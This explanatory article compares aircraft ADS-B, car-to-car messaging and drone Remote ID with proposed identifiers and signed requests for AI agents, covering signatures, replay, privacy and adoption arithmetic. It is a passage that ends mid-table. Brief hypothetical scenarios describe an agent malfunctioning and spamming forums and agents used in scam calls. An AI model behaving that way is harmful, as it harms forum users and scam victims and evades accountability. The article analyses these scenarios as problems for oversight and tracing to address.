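# Broadcasting identity and position: aircraft transponders, vehicle messaging and identifiers for AI agents

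## What it means for a machine to announce its identity and position

To broadcast its identity and position, a machine repeatedly sends a message that identifies it and gives its location, which anyone in range can read. Airliners and some cars do this. In the last few years, researchers and companies have proposed related schemes for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user by operating websites and other software. A few of these schemes are already in use. In each case, a stranger has to rely on the machine's own message when deciding how to act towards it.

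An airliner sends its messages from a radio unit called a transponder, using a system named Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast, or ADS-B. The FAA's *Ins and Outs*, an introduction from the US aviation regulator, explains the name. The system is automatic because the pilot does nothing, and dependent because the position comes from satellite navigation or another navigation system on the aircraft. It provides surveillance by giving others the aircraft's identity and its position in three dimensions, and it is a broadcast because anyone with the right receiver can pick it up. The aircraft transmits once a second, whereas radar updates every 5 to 12 seconds. The messages include an identifier, a string that refers to one particular entity, here a 24-bit aircraft address. Sending is called "ADS-B Out" and receiving is called "ADS-B In".

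Cars do something similar over shorter distances. In vehicle-to-vehicle messaging (V2V), a car radios its speed, heading and brake status to the vehicles around it, so that a driver can be warned of someone braking hard beyond a blind corner. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), a proposal from the US road-safety regulator, would have put this in every new light vehicle, with a range of 300 metres or more. Such cars are on the road in Europe. Volkswagen has built more than two million, according to its *A milestone for greater road safety*. They exchange warnings and location data over distances of up to 800 metres without a mobile network. The wider term V2X also covers messages to and from traffic lights and other equipment.

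Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to book a hotel room. The agent opens the booking site in a browser that runs in the cloud, and each request it sends carries a cryptographic signature and the address "https://chatgpt.com". The site, or the company that filters its traffic, can fetch OpenAI's public keys from that address, check the signature and let through a request it might have blocked from an unknown bot. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes this arrangement for site owners. The signature identifies the service but not which of its many sessions sent the request. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance, meaning each running copy with its own history of interaction.

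### Broadcasting to all, presenting to one

Aircraft and cars broadcast to any receiver in range. An AI agent presents its identifier to one counterpart, such as a booking site, normally over an encrypted connection, so nobody else on the internet learns of the visit. This is often called presentation on request, although the request can be implicit. OpenAI's browser, for example, signs all its requests without being asked. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the draft web standard for such signatures, also lets a site reject an unsigned request and ask for a signed one. The two arrangements differ mainly in who can read the message, and less in who starts the exchange.

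A broadcaster does not know who is listening, so it must send everyone the same content, and no receiver can question it before relying on the message. In a two-way exchange, the other party can ask for more information, refuse service, or set a test that only the genuine sender could pass. But third parties have no record of the exchange, so anyone investigating what an agent did has to consult the records of the sites it dealt with or go to the company that ran it.

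A missing signal also means different things in aviation and on the web. A pilot who relies on ADS-B alone cannot tell an aircraft that is not transmitting from empty sky, which is a strong reason for the US requirement that aircraft in most controlled airspace carry ADS-B Out. A booking site that receives an unsigned request knows that somebody is there, but not who. Meunier and Major add that a missing signature is no evidence that the sender is automated, human or evasive. The site can then set its own policy for unsigned requests, because the visitor wants something from it.

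### What counts as a position

For a machine with a body, position means coordinates, and usually a velocity or a speed and heading to go with them. These are useful because every receiver shares the same coordinate system and the same physics. Let d be the position of one aircraft relative to another and w its relative velocity. If both hold their course, they come closest after a time

t = −(d · w) / |w|²

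and their separation at that moment is |d + t w|. Two airliners ten nautical miles apart, flying head-on at 450 knots each, have 40 seconds. At that speed an aircraft covers about 230 metres every second, so an old position is a wrong position. The US legal minimum, in the eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, allows at most 2.0 seconds between measuring a position and transmitting it, and the aircraft must correct for any delay beyond 0.6 seconds by projecting its position forward.

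Because a software agent has no coordinates that matter to anyone, its nearest equivalent to a position is whatever it is working on: the site, the account, the page or file, the task. Existing signatures already include some of this. In August 2025 the developer Simon Willison published a request from ChatGPT's agent whose signature covered the site name, the page path and the request method, which distinguishes fetching a page from submitting something to it. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, Visa's and Mastercard's protocols for shopping agents add a signed tag that marks the agent as either browsing or paying, a rough counterpart to heading.

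A design should not rely heavily on this analogy, because websites have no distance between them to put into the formula above. Two agents reading the same hotel page do not harm each other, but two agents trading on one customer's account at different brokers might. Chan and colleagues treat instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect some shared entity, such as a user's bank account. The useful test for software is therefore whether two agents affect the same thing, not how close they are.

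An aircraft is also in only one place at a time, and its next position must be within a second's flight of the last, so receivers can reject a track that jumps. An AI agent can open sessions at fifty sites in the same second, so a false report of its location won't necessarily look odd.

The third difference is that a pilot learns the other aircraft's position from the broadcast, whereas the booking site knows which page the agent wants before it looks at any signature, because the request is for that page. Signing the page name ties the signature to that page so that nobody can reuse it on another. The site does not know the agent's wider task or its dealings elsewhere. The agent would have to volunteer those, and the site has no equivalent of radar to check them against.

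### Signatures, certificates and replayed messages

A digital signature depends on a pair of very large numbers called keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the sender's software runs a fixed calculation on the exact text and the private key, then attaches the result as the signature. Anyone can then run a second calculation on the message, the signature and the public key. It succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature and nobody has altered the text since. Signatures are the basic defence against spoofing, which means sending a message that claims a false identity, position or other fact. ADS-B messages are unsigned. Their only check is a checksum, which anyone can recompute for a forgery, as Electronic Cats' *Assess ADS-B message authenticity* demonstrates.

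A public key is a number that does not identify its holder. The receiver learns whose key it is from a certificate, a statement signed by a trusted authority that the key belongs to a holder with certain rights. The authorities and procedures that issue, check and withdraw certificates make up a public key infrastructure, or PKI.

Cars have to trust messages from vehicles they have never met, often with no internet connection. ISO/TC 204's *A Beginner's Guide to Intelligent Transportation System (ITS) Cybersecurity* centres its account on this problem. The receiving car therefore holds the public keys of the trusted authorities in advance. When a message arrives from an unknown vehicle, the car first checks the authority's signature on that vehicle's certificate, then uses the key in the certificate to check the signature on the message. Finally, it checks that the certificate permits this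 kind of message, since the right to send safety messages does not include the right to ask a traffic light for priority. The car can do all of this without contacting a server. The web scheme for agents can use a lighter method because the site is online anyway. The site fetches the key from the address that the agent supplies and relies on the web's existing PKI to authenticate the host at that address.

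A signature alone does not prevent a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. The signature is still valid because the message is unchanged. If someone recorded a car's emergency-braking message and retransmitted it on the same stretch of road the next morning, it would pass if only the signature were checked.

There are two usual remedies for replay. The sender can include the time in the signed text, so that receivers can discard messages that are too old. Or the receiver can send a fresh random value, called a challenge, for the sender to sign and return. A challenge needs two-way communication, so it suits an agent visiting a website but not an airliner broadcasting to every receiver in range. A weaker option is for the sender to choose the random value, which is then called a nonce. A receiver can reject a nonce it has seen before, but this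 doesn't protect a receiver that missed the original message. Signing the position or site name also helps, because a receiver can then detect a message recorded at a different junction or website.

How well a signature protects a request from reuse depends on what it contains and how long it is valid. Willison's request carried a nonce and a validity period of one hour, and reached the server about two seconds after the agent signed it. In their draft, Meunier and Major recommend a validity period of no more than 24 hours, do not require a nonce, and accept a signature that covers only the site's name and the address of the agent's keys. Anyone who observes a request with that minimum signature can reuse the signature on any page of the same site until it expires. Both kinds of request conform to the draft, so a site that wants the stronger kind has to ask for it.

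### Four questions for the receiver

Whoever receives one of these messages, in a cockpit or on a web server, has four things to find out:

1. Who sent this?
2. Is it fresh?
3. Is it true?
4. Who answers for it?

A signature shows who sent a message, but it shows that the message is fresh only if the signed part includes a time or a challenge. Lohe and Allen list the checks that Cloudflare, a network company, runs on shopping agents' requests on a merchant's behalf. To check who sent a request, Cloudflare confirms that the signature is present, fetches the key, rebuilds the signed text and verifies the signature. To check that the request is fresh, it confirms that the current time falls within the validity period and that the nonce is new. It also confirms that the tag for browsing or paying is valid. None of these checks tests whether the agent's statements are true or identifies the person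 behind them.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows only that a holder of a published key signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* goes further and promises merchants that a validated request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The mathematics of the signature supports the first two claims, but for the third a merchant has to rely on Visa's vetting of the agent.

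A message signed with a genuine key can still be false. If a car's satellite receiver is faulty or under attack and gives the wrong position, the car will sign that position anyway. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish between verifiable and accurate IDs for AI systems. They note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the system's properties and risks. An ID that linked to that card could have passed every cryptographic check and still misinformed the reader.

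The fourth question is which person or organisation is answerable for what the machine does, and the answer is usually in a record outside the message. An aircraft's address is a globally unique code for the airframe, according to *How ADS-B works* from CASA, Australia's aviation regulator, so an investigator can look it up in a register. The address on an agent's request leads to whoever published the keys, which may be a company that knows nothing of the user's intentions. Jack Forestell's *From bot to buyer* (2025), written for Visa, lists "who is the consumer behind the agent" as a separate question from whether the agent has authority to engage. A dishonest operator can also drop one address and set up another, and the web draft includes nothing to prevent this.

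### What the schemes are for

Identity and position schemes serve four purposes, and each depends on answering different questions. Avoiding collisions requires current, correct positions but hardly requires names, since a pilot does not need to know who owns the aircraft ahead.

Coordination includes cases such as a car slowing for a queue its driver cannot yet see, or a fire engine requesting a green light. The traffic light does not need the fire engine's name, but it does need proof that the vehicle is entitled to priority. That entitlement is an attribute, meaning a fact attached to an identifier. AI agents that share a task would have similar needs.

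The booking site uses identity mainly to control access. Forestell writes that merchants have spent decades tuning their fraud systems to block activity that does not look human, and that an agent on a legitimate task triggers them. OpenAI therefore asks sites to admit its verified browser for sign-in and checkout. The site needs to check whether the visitor is one it has decided to admit, and the visitor's position hardly matters.

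Tracing responsibility after an event requires a lasting identifier and stored records. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, an agent malfunctions and begins to spam discussion forums. Several services report the same ID to the deployer, the company that runs the agent, which can then investigate and shut the agent down. A token issued by one hotel-booking service would not be enough, because other services would not recognize it.

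The purposes can conflict. ADS-B uses one lasting address both to keep aircraft apart and to trace them, so a stranger who receives the signal to avoid a collision can also track the aircraft. NHTSA's proposal for cars kept the owner's name and address and the vehicle identification number out of the message, so the driver behind could brake in time without learning whose car was in front.

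## Deciding whether a broadcast is worth having

Radios, displays and certificate authorities cost money, and a public signal lets strangers follow whoever sends it. A designer therefore needs some estimate of what the broadcast would prevent. A rough one is the product of three numbers:

gain per year = H × c × e

H is the yearly harm of the kind the message addresses, such as deaths in midair collisions. The coverage c is the share of dangerous encounters in which a message gets from a sender to a receiver. The effectiveness e is the share of those encounters in which somebody acts on the message in time and avoids the harm. For aircraft there is now a very detailed study of one accident, for cars there is a forecast, and for AI agents the case still rests on scenarios.

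### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet from Wichita was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US accident investigators, the helicopter was not sending its position by ADS-B. Military rules did not require it to, but its transponder could not have done so anyway because the settings were wrong, probably since the Army installed the unit in April 2023. Nobody noticed in the 21 months before the collision. The Army did not regularly check its transponders, and inspectors later found wrong settings on several other helicopters in the same battalion.

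The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. Radar was tracking the helicopter, so the controller already had its position, and an ADS-B signal would not have appreciably changed the timing of the conflict alert in the tower. The jet had no ADS-B In to receive the signal, so its crew would have gained nothing either, and c in the formula was zero.

The investigators then simulated the warnings that a cockpit display with ADS-B In would have given. They could include the helicopter, which was not broadcasting ADS-B, because US ground stations rebroadcast the radar positions of such aircraft to anyone with a receiver. The table compares the simulated warnings with the real ones.

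| Warning | Seconds before impact |
|---|---|
| Jet, simulated ADS-B In display, first alert | 59 |
| Helicopter, traffic app on the pilots' tablets (simulated) | 48 |
| Jet, simulated ADS-B In display, second alert | 35 |
| Jet, simulated newer collision-avoidance system (ACAS Xa) | about 27 |
| Jet, the alert its crew actually received | 19 |
| Jet, the crew's first visible reaction | about 1 |

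The alert at 19 seconds came from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners already carry, which interrogates other aircraft's transponders. It announced only "Traffic, traffic". The simulated display would have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending". FAA guidance allows about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger, decide and manoeuvre. The real alert therefore left under seven seconds to spare, while the simulated one would have left more than 46.

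It is harder to say whether the extra 40 seconds would have saved the jet. City lights hid the helicopter from the jet's crew until about ten seconds before impact, so an earlier alert would not have made it much easier to see. The airline had also trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone, so the crew would have had to act on the display itself, perhaps by querying the controller or abandoning the approach. The NTSB wrote that better traffic information could have enabled earlier action. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, has gone further, saying that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The simulation supports the weaker statement, because it measured warning time, which is not enough on its own to determine e.

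The tablets show how low e can be. Both helicopter pilots had access to an app that could have alerted them to the jet 48 seconds before the collision. Army pilots told investigators that they did not watch tablets on these low-level routes because the flying was too demanding, and their helmets could not receive the app's audio.

Issuing collision-avoidance instructions at lower altitudes did better in simulation. TCAS issues instructions to climb or descend as well as traffic alerts, but it suppresses the instructions near the ground, and the jet was too low to get one. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reran the encounter with ACAS Xa issuing instructions down to 300 feet, and the risk of a near miss fell by more than 90%, even with no ADS-B signal from the helicopter. The runs assumed that pilots ignored traffic alerts and obeyed every instruction after five seconds, so the result doesn't include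 any benefit from alerting pilots to nearby traffic.

Changing the helicopter route was another way to remove the hazard. The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the route close to a runway approach first among the probable causes, and the FAA took that stretch off its charts about six weeks after the crash. Position records could have prompted the change earlier. They show that airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA had these data but did not spot the risk.

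A missing signal sometimes matters directly. In March 2026, an Air Canada jet and a fire vehicle collided on the ground at LaGuardia Airport in New York. *Senate Hearing Focuses On ADS-B In Mandate* (Ryan, 2026) reports the preliminary finding that the airport's surface detection system gave no alert because the vehicle had no transponder.

### The bill to require receivers

In November 2024, two months before the Potomac collision, the FAA told the NTSB that existing ADS-B requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more. After the accident, an FAA official testified that the agency supported requiring ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is required. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed the ALERT Act in April 2026. The leaders of four committees announced a compromise on 7 December 2026 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*,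 2026). *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that commercial, business, military and private aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out would have to carry and operate ADS-B In by 31 December 2031. The compromise also narrows a military exemption from broadcasting.

The agreement is not law. Corry (2026), in *USA lawmakers push ADS-B In collision-avoidance mandate toward 2031*, reported on 9 December that neither chamber had voted on it and that the full text was still pending. Lawmakers expect to attach the agreement to a year-end government funding bill.

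The main dispute over effectiveness is what counts as a receiver. Larger aircraft would need built-in cockpit systems with audible and visual alerts, while some others could use portable devices (Daleo, 2026, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*). *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported in November that the main pilots' union wants built-in displays throughout. The Black Hawk's unwatched tablets support the union's position, at least for demanding flying near a busy airport. For a private pilot with no traffic display, a cheap portable one is probably still a large improvement.

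The five-year wait reflects the work involved. No approved ADS-B In product existed for the jet's model at the time of the crash, and industry witnesses at the June hearing that Ryan covered cited certification, parts supply and repair shop capacity.

### What car-to-car messages might prevent

When NHTSA proposed its V2V rule in 2017, it estimated the benefits of two warnings. One tells a driver that it is unsafe to enter an intersection because another vehicle is crossing, and the other tells a driver not to turn left across an oncoming car. NHTSA calculated that thirty years after the rule took effect, the two warnings would prevent roughly 425,000 to 595,000 crashes and 955 to 1,321 deaths a year, at a cost of about $135 to $301 per new vehicle.

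These numbers depend on nearly every car on the road having a radio by then. They also depend on carmakers choosing to add the two warnings, since the rule would have required only the radio and the message, and on drivers responding to the warnings about as well as NHTSA's modelling predicted. NHTSA had to rely on modelling because no country had a fully equipped fleet to observe. The estimate is best taken as a ceiling for two applications in a mature system, and it is of little use for judging the first ten years.

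NHTSA never issued a final rule, and it withdrew the proposal in 2023. The proposal centred on dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a radio technology related to Wi-Fi that was by then being phased out. In 2020 the FCC, which regulates the US airwaves, gave 45 of the 75 megahertz reserved for vehicle messaging to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses. It ordered vehicle messaging in the rest to switch to cellular V2X (C-V2X), a rival technology derived from mobile phones. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) gives three reasons: the DSRC services had not materialised in twenty years, other technologies could supply or already supplied many of the safety features, and faster Wi-Fi would benefit the public.

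The second reason applies to any broadcast scheme. A car's cameras and radar work from the day of purchase, whatever other drivers have bought, and each improvement in them reduces the harm H left for V2V to prevent. The remaining harm comes mostly from hazards that on-board sensors cannot detect, such as a car behind a building at a blind junction.

### The arithmetic of adoption

Neither driver gets a warning unless both cars have the radio. If a share p of vehicles has it and vehicles meet at random, both cars have it in p² of encounters. 范 (2026) reports in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？*, an article for a Chinese business newspaper, that carmakers in China delivered 344,000 new passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X in the first half of 2026, 4.03% of the total. If 4.03% of all cars on the road had C-V2X, both cars would have it in 0.0403² = 0.16% of encounters, or about one in 600. This overstates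 coverage today, because 4.03% is a share of new sales and older cars are less likely to have the radio.

The same formula explains why buyers and carmakers hold back. A driver who buys an equipped car can receive warnings in a share p of encounters, and the other driver can receive them in those same encounters. The total benefit is therefore proportional to 2p, twice the buyer's own, and both are close to zero when p is small. Fan Ju, an executive at a company that sells C-V2X equipment, told the newspaper that some carmakers consider the equipment a weaker selling point than a large screen. China's earlier standards were only recommendations, so those carmakers could leave it out.

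Aircraft in busy US airspace avoid this problem because they must all transmit already. An operator who adds ADS-B In sees the surrounding traffic immediately, whether or not other operators add it. If a share p of aircraft has a working display, the chance that at least one crew gets a warning in an encounter between two aircraft is 1 − (1 − p)². Similarly, a website can start checking agents' identifiers on its own, and it benefits on the share of agent visits that carry one.

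| Share equipped (p) | Cars: both have the radio | Aircraft: at least one crew has a display, all transmit | Website: visits with a checkable identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.03% | 0.16% | 7.9% | 4.03% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 44% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 99% | 90% |

If a mandate covers only new cars, the coverage in the p² column rises slowly. If a country replaces a fifteenth of its cars each year, oldest first, a third of them have the radio after five years and two thirds after ten, which gives coverage of 11% and 44%. These delays make NHTSA's choice of a thirty-year horizon look reasonable, along with a government's reluctance to accept the cost now.

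Vehicles do not meet at random, though, and a planner can use this to raise coverage. If 4% of a country's traffic has the radio and is spread evenly, coverage is 0.16%. If all the equipped vehicles instead drive in districts that hold a tenth of the traffic, their share there is 40%, coverage there is 16%, and national coverage is 1.6%, ten times higher. Trucks on a few freight corridors, or taxis in one city, would come close to this. A planner can also install one end of the link at the roadside. A traffic light that transmits helps every equipped car that passes it, so coverage at that junction is p instead of p². China had installed more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026, according to 范.

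Incompatible radios reduce the benefit. If a share p of vehicles is equipped and they divide evenly between two standards that cannot communicate with each other, each group covers (p/2)² of encounters. Together they cover p²/2, half of what a single standard would. The FCC declined to write a particular version of C-V2X into its rules, although the chipmaker Autotalks told it that three successive releases do not interoperate. The agency expects industry to keep equipment compatible. Its approach avoids freezing the technology, but in an even split it leaves half the benefit dependent on voluntary agreement.

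### Where governments require vehicle radios

The next US deadline is 14 December 2026, when permission to use the older DSRC radios ends. FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) explains how operators of roadside equipment can switch to C-V2X before then. No car has to carry either kind of radio after that date. Few DSRC radios will have to stop transmitting, since the FCC calls two decades of DSRC deployment "extremely sparse" and counted 124 active licence holders in early 2025.

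China is moving towards requiring direct C-V2X radios, starting with commercial vehicles. In July 2026 the transport ministry's office published a national standard for comment, which is still a draft. It would require every new commercial passenger vehicle, goods vehicle and tractor-trailer to leave the factory with a radio, starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. An unnamed industry source told 范 that a working group is also drafting a compulsory standard for vehicles more generally. Commercial vehicles are a sensible place to begin because they spend more hours on the road than private cars, so each radio covers more encounters.

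India has the earliest fixed date. In July 2026 its government gazetted a plan to require C-V2X in all motor vehicles, including two-wheelers, from 1 October 2028. 范 notes that India will be the first country with a compulsory rollout on such a scale if it keeps to the plan. Including two-wheelers makes the plan harder to carry out but more valuable, because a V2V system that omits them gives no warning about them.

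Safety ratings offer a middle course between mandating the radio and leaving it to the market. The 2027 edition of China's new-car safety rating programme will increase its C-V2X test cases from three to six, make the existing ones harder, and raise the threshold for its active-safety score from 70% to 80%. Carmakers may still omit the radio, but doing so can now affect a rating that buyers read.

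### The case for agent identifiers

For AI agents, H, c and e are all unknown. Chan and colleagues based their argument on situations where an identifier for each instance would help, and three of these cover most of the cases.

The first is shutting down a malfunctioning agent, such as the one spamming forums. Each forum can already block the account it sees, so a shared identifier adds most when the agent is active on several at once. It also depends on a deployer who can act on the reports. If the user runs the agent on a personal computer or rented hardware, which Chan and colleagues call a decentralised setting, the complaint has to reach the user, who may be responsible for the agent's behaviour.

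In the second case, somebody wants to know whether an agent holds a safety certificate before dealing with it. Published system documentation already lists a product's evaluations and known weaknesses, but any attacker can claim to be that product. An identifier linking this particular instance to the certificate would solve that problem if the reader trusts whoever wrote the identifier. Even then, if certification is a poor predictor of how an agent will behave, proving that the agent is certified prevents little harm.

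The third case, tracing scam calls, perhaps involves the most serious harm. Watermarks could show that a voice was synthetic, but an ordinary watermark does not indicate which system produced it or for whom. An investigator could use an identifier to find the deployer and, if the deployer has checked its customers' identities, the caller. Chan and colleagues suggest that government authorities may be the only suitable recipients of such user details. However, scammers have a strong incentive to use agents without identifiers.

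This last point changes how the benefit grows with adoption. The p² and p formulas assume that equipped and unequipped parties are equally dangerous, which is roughly true of cars but not of scammers. Suppose 1% of the visits to a site come from harmful agents and none of them carries an identifier. If half of all visits carry one, harmful visits make up 2% of the remainder, and if nine in ten do, they make up 10%. The identifiers don't reveal which visits are harmful, but they let the site focus its suspicion on a smaller group, and the benefit becomes large only when p is high.

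A site can try to raise p by treating unidentified visitors worse. Chan and colleagues propose that services which let agents make payments could limit how often an unidentified agent may act, but they say agents without identifiers should keep their access. They recommend "limited experimentation", mainly where agents move money or contact people, and acknowledge privacy and security risks and uncertainty about the wider effects on society. This modest recommendation fits the evidence, which so far includes no count of incidents that an identifier would have shortened or prevented.

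Banks, booking sites and deployers could start that count without building anything new. For each complaint about an agent, they would record whether they could find out who ran it, how long it took to reach someone able to stop it, and whether the agent had a reason to hide. The first two figures would show how much harm comes from not knowing whom to call, and the third how much of that harm a voluntary identifier could address.

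## Choosing what the message says

Each field in a broadcast takes up radio time and gives strangers a little more information, so a designer needs a reason to include it. Engineers have made these choices quite differently for aircraft, cars and drones, mostly because the receivers use the messages for different purposes.

### Aircraft: 112 bits

An ADS-B message is 112 bits long, and its fields always come in the same order.

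| Bits | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Format | 17 for ADS-B from an aircraft's transponder |
| 6–8 | Capability | The kind of transponder, and sometimes whether the aircraft is airborne |
| 9–32 | Aircraft address | The 24-bit identifier |
| 33–88 | Payload | A five-bit type code, then 51 bits of data |
| 89–112 | Parity | An error check |

Each character in the message 8D4840D6202CC371C32CE0576098 stands for four bits. The first two characters encode the message format, 17, and the aircraft's status, airborne. The next six, 4840D6, are the address, which a public database matches to a Fokker 70 airliner registered as PH-KZD. The type code is 4, so the payload is a callsign, KLM1023. The last six characters are the parity.

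Fifty-one bits cannot hold everything an aircraft has to report, so the aircraft sends several types of message. In flight it sends its position and velocity twice a second each, and its callsign every five seconds. Status reports and the altitude selected on the autopilot bring the total to between five and six messages a second.

The aircraft address links these pieces, so a receiver that picks up two aircraft at once can match each velocity to the right position. A random number that stayed the same for one flight would work equally well, so the address needs to be permanent only for tracing.

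Aircraft compress the position they send. For latitude, the aircraft divides the globe into zones of 6 degrees and sends only how far through its zone it is, in 17 bits, which gives steps of about 5 metres. Alternate messages use slightly larger zones of about 6.1 degrees, and the receiver finds the one latitude that fits both. The same method works on a line numbered 0 to 19. If the sender is at 14, it first sends the remainder after dividing by 4, which is 2, and then the remainder after dividing by 5, which is 4. The points 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 fit the first message and 4, 9, 14 and 19 fit the second, so the sender must be at 14. Sending the full latitude at the same resolution would take 22 bits, but with the compressed form a receiver that has just started listening needs two messages to fix a position.

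The parity bits are the checksum that Electronic Cats recomputed when forging a message, so they don't authenticate the sender. The message also has no sequence number or time of day, so receivers have to rely on its arrival time.

Even at 14 bytes, these messages can crowd the channel. US rules bar most drones from ADS-B Out, partly because they could saturate the frequency, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. Each message occupies the channel for 120 microseconds, so by a rough calculation, about 1,500 aircraft within range, each sending 5.6 messages a second, would fill it even if no messages overlapped. Real transmitters do not take turns, so their messages would start to interfere with each other well before that. The FAA expected the US commercial drone fleet alone to pass one million by the end of 2025.

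### Cars: up to ten messages a second

The American car message is the Basic Safety Message (BSM), which the engineering body SAE International (2024) defines in its standard J2735. NHTSA's withdrawn proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2017), gives a reason for each field.

Position had to be accurate to 1.5 metres, half the width of a lane, so that a receiving car could tell which lane the sender was in. Height had to be accurate only to 3 metres, enough to separate a car on an overpass from one on the road below. The message would also have included speed to within 1 km/h, heading, acceleration, yaw rate (how fast the car is turning), gear and steering wheel angle, which was partly a check on the heading. Up to 23 earlier positions, covering the last 300 metres, would have helped receivers work out the shape of the road. Flags would have marked events such as braking harder than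 0.4 g or an airbag going off.

The BSM identifies the sender with a random temporary number and a message counter. NHTSA considered adding the vehicle identification number, which could have helped a police car prove its status to a traffic light, but left it out because its privacy experts warned of the risk.

Cars were to send this message ten times a second, with a small random offset so that neighbours would not all transmit together. A car transmitting all day at that rate would send 864,000 messages, which Laskov's *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard*, a December 2026 post on Europe's system, also gives as the daily maximum per vehicle. An ordinary car sends far fewer, since one that is on for an hour sends at most 36,000.

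The European message, called the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM), usually goes out less often still. The standards body ETSI ties its rate to the car's movement. The car checks at least every tenth of a second whether, since its last message, it has moved more than 4 metres, turned more than 4 degrees or changed speed by more than 0.5 metres per second. If so, it sends a new one, provided the channel is not congested. Otherwise it sends one a second. At a steady 50 km/h, a car takes 0.29 seconds to cover 4 metres, so with a check every tenth of a second it sends a message every 0.3 seconds, or 12,000 an hour. It would have to exceed 144 km/h to send ten a second based on distance alone.

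ETSI also sorts the fields by how quickly they change. Position, speed and heading go into every message, the state of the lights goes out at most twice a second, and some nearly static data only every ten seconds. *Privacy by Design Aspects of C-V2X* (2020), from 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, puts a car message at about 200 bytes, including the signature and certificate. Receivers can pick it up from about a kilometre away in good conditions and 300 metres in congested ones.

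### Drones: the operator's position as well

Most drones are not allowed to use ADS-B Out, so the FAA created a separate broadcast for them called Remote ID. It covers every drone that must be registered, including all those flown commercially under the FAA's standard small-drone rules. According to the FAA's *Remote ID Talking Points* (2024), the message contains an identifier, the drone's position, altitude and velocity, the control station's position and altitude, an emergency status and the time. Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, whose message gives the take-off point in place of the control station, according to eCFR's *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules*. Neither version has to include a signature.

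The pilot of an airliner or the driver of a car is on board, so the machine's position is also theirs. A drone's operator may be far from it, and a police officer who wants a dangerous flight to stop has to find that person. The control station field lets the officer do so, but it also lets anybody else within range find the operator. Rupprecht Law, a US aviation law practice, notes that most personal wireless devices will be able to pick up the broadcast, and Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* gives the range as 2 to 3 miles. An angry neighbour could use the broadcast to walk to the operator without learning their name.

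The rule lets a standard drone broadcast a session ID instead of its serial number. As Defense Daily explained when the FAA first proposed the idea, this hides both the operator's identity and the links between repeated flights. However, the FAA had set no policy for issuing session IDs by July 2024, and Drone U's *FAA Remote ID Rules for Drones (2026)*, a training company's guide, still describes them as a future option, so in practice drones broadcast a permanent serial number. Smith's *Trusted Multifaceted Remote ID* describes a proposed upgrade that would add authentication and identifiers lasting a single session.

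| | Aircraft (ADS-B) | Cars (BSM and CAM) | Drones (Remote ID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Permanent by default | Temporary | Permanent serial number; session ID allowed but not yet in use |
| Range | About 350 km from cruising height | 300 m to 1 km | 3 to 5 km |
| Rate | Position and velocity, twice a second each | 10 a second (US); 1 to 10 a second (Europe) | At least once a second |
| Who can look up the owner | Anyone, in most cases | Only the certificate authorities | FAA and law enforcement |
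| Signed | No | Yes | Not required |

An aircraft's signal can travel about √(2Rh) before the curve of the Earth blocks it, where h is the aircraft's height and R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km. From 10 km up, that is 357 km. One rooftop antenna could therefore cover as much as 400,000 square kilometres of high-altitude traffic, while a roadside one covers about three square kilometres of cars. This wider coverage makes an aircraft's permanent address much easier to exploit for tracking than a car's temporary identity. The US standard also has a car change its signing certificate every five minutes, according to teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT, 2026).

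### Which fields a receiver needs

A designer who copies one of these formats also copies its assumptions about who is listening. It is safer to ask, for each proposed field, what the receiver would do differently without it. If the answer is nothing, the designer should drop the field. If the field matters only after an accident, it belongs in a record that an investigator can obtain. If it matters at the time, the designer can make it as coarse as possible without changing the receiver's decision. 5GAA lists a similar principle, minimum disclosure, under which a user reveals no more than the system needs for normal operation.

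The test gives roughly the fields below for two agents with very different receivers. One is a delivery robot that carries parcels along the pavement at walking speed and sometimes crosses a road, where an approaching car has to avoid it. The other is a purchasing agent that buys furniture and supplies online for a small firm, and a shop has to decide whether to accept its order.

| | Delivery robot, to an approaching car | Purchasing agent, to a shop |
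|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Random number, new at each crossing | Random number, new for each visit |
| Type | Small, slow machine | Automated buyer, browsing or paying |
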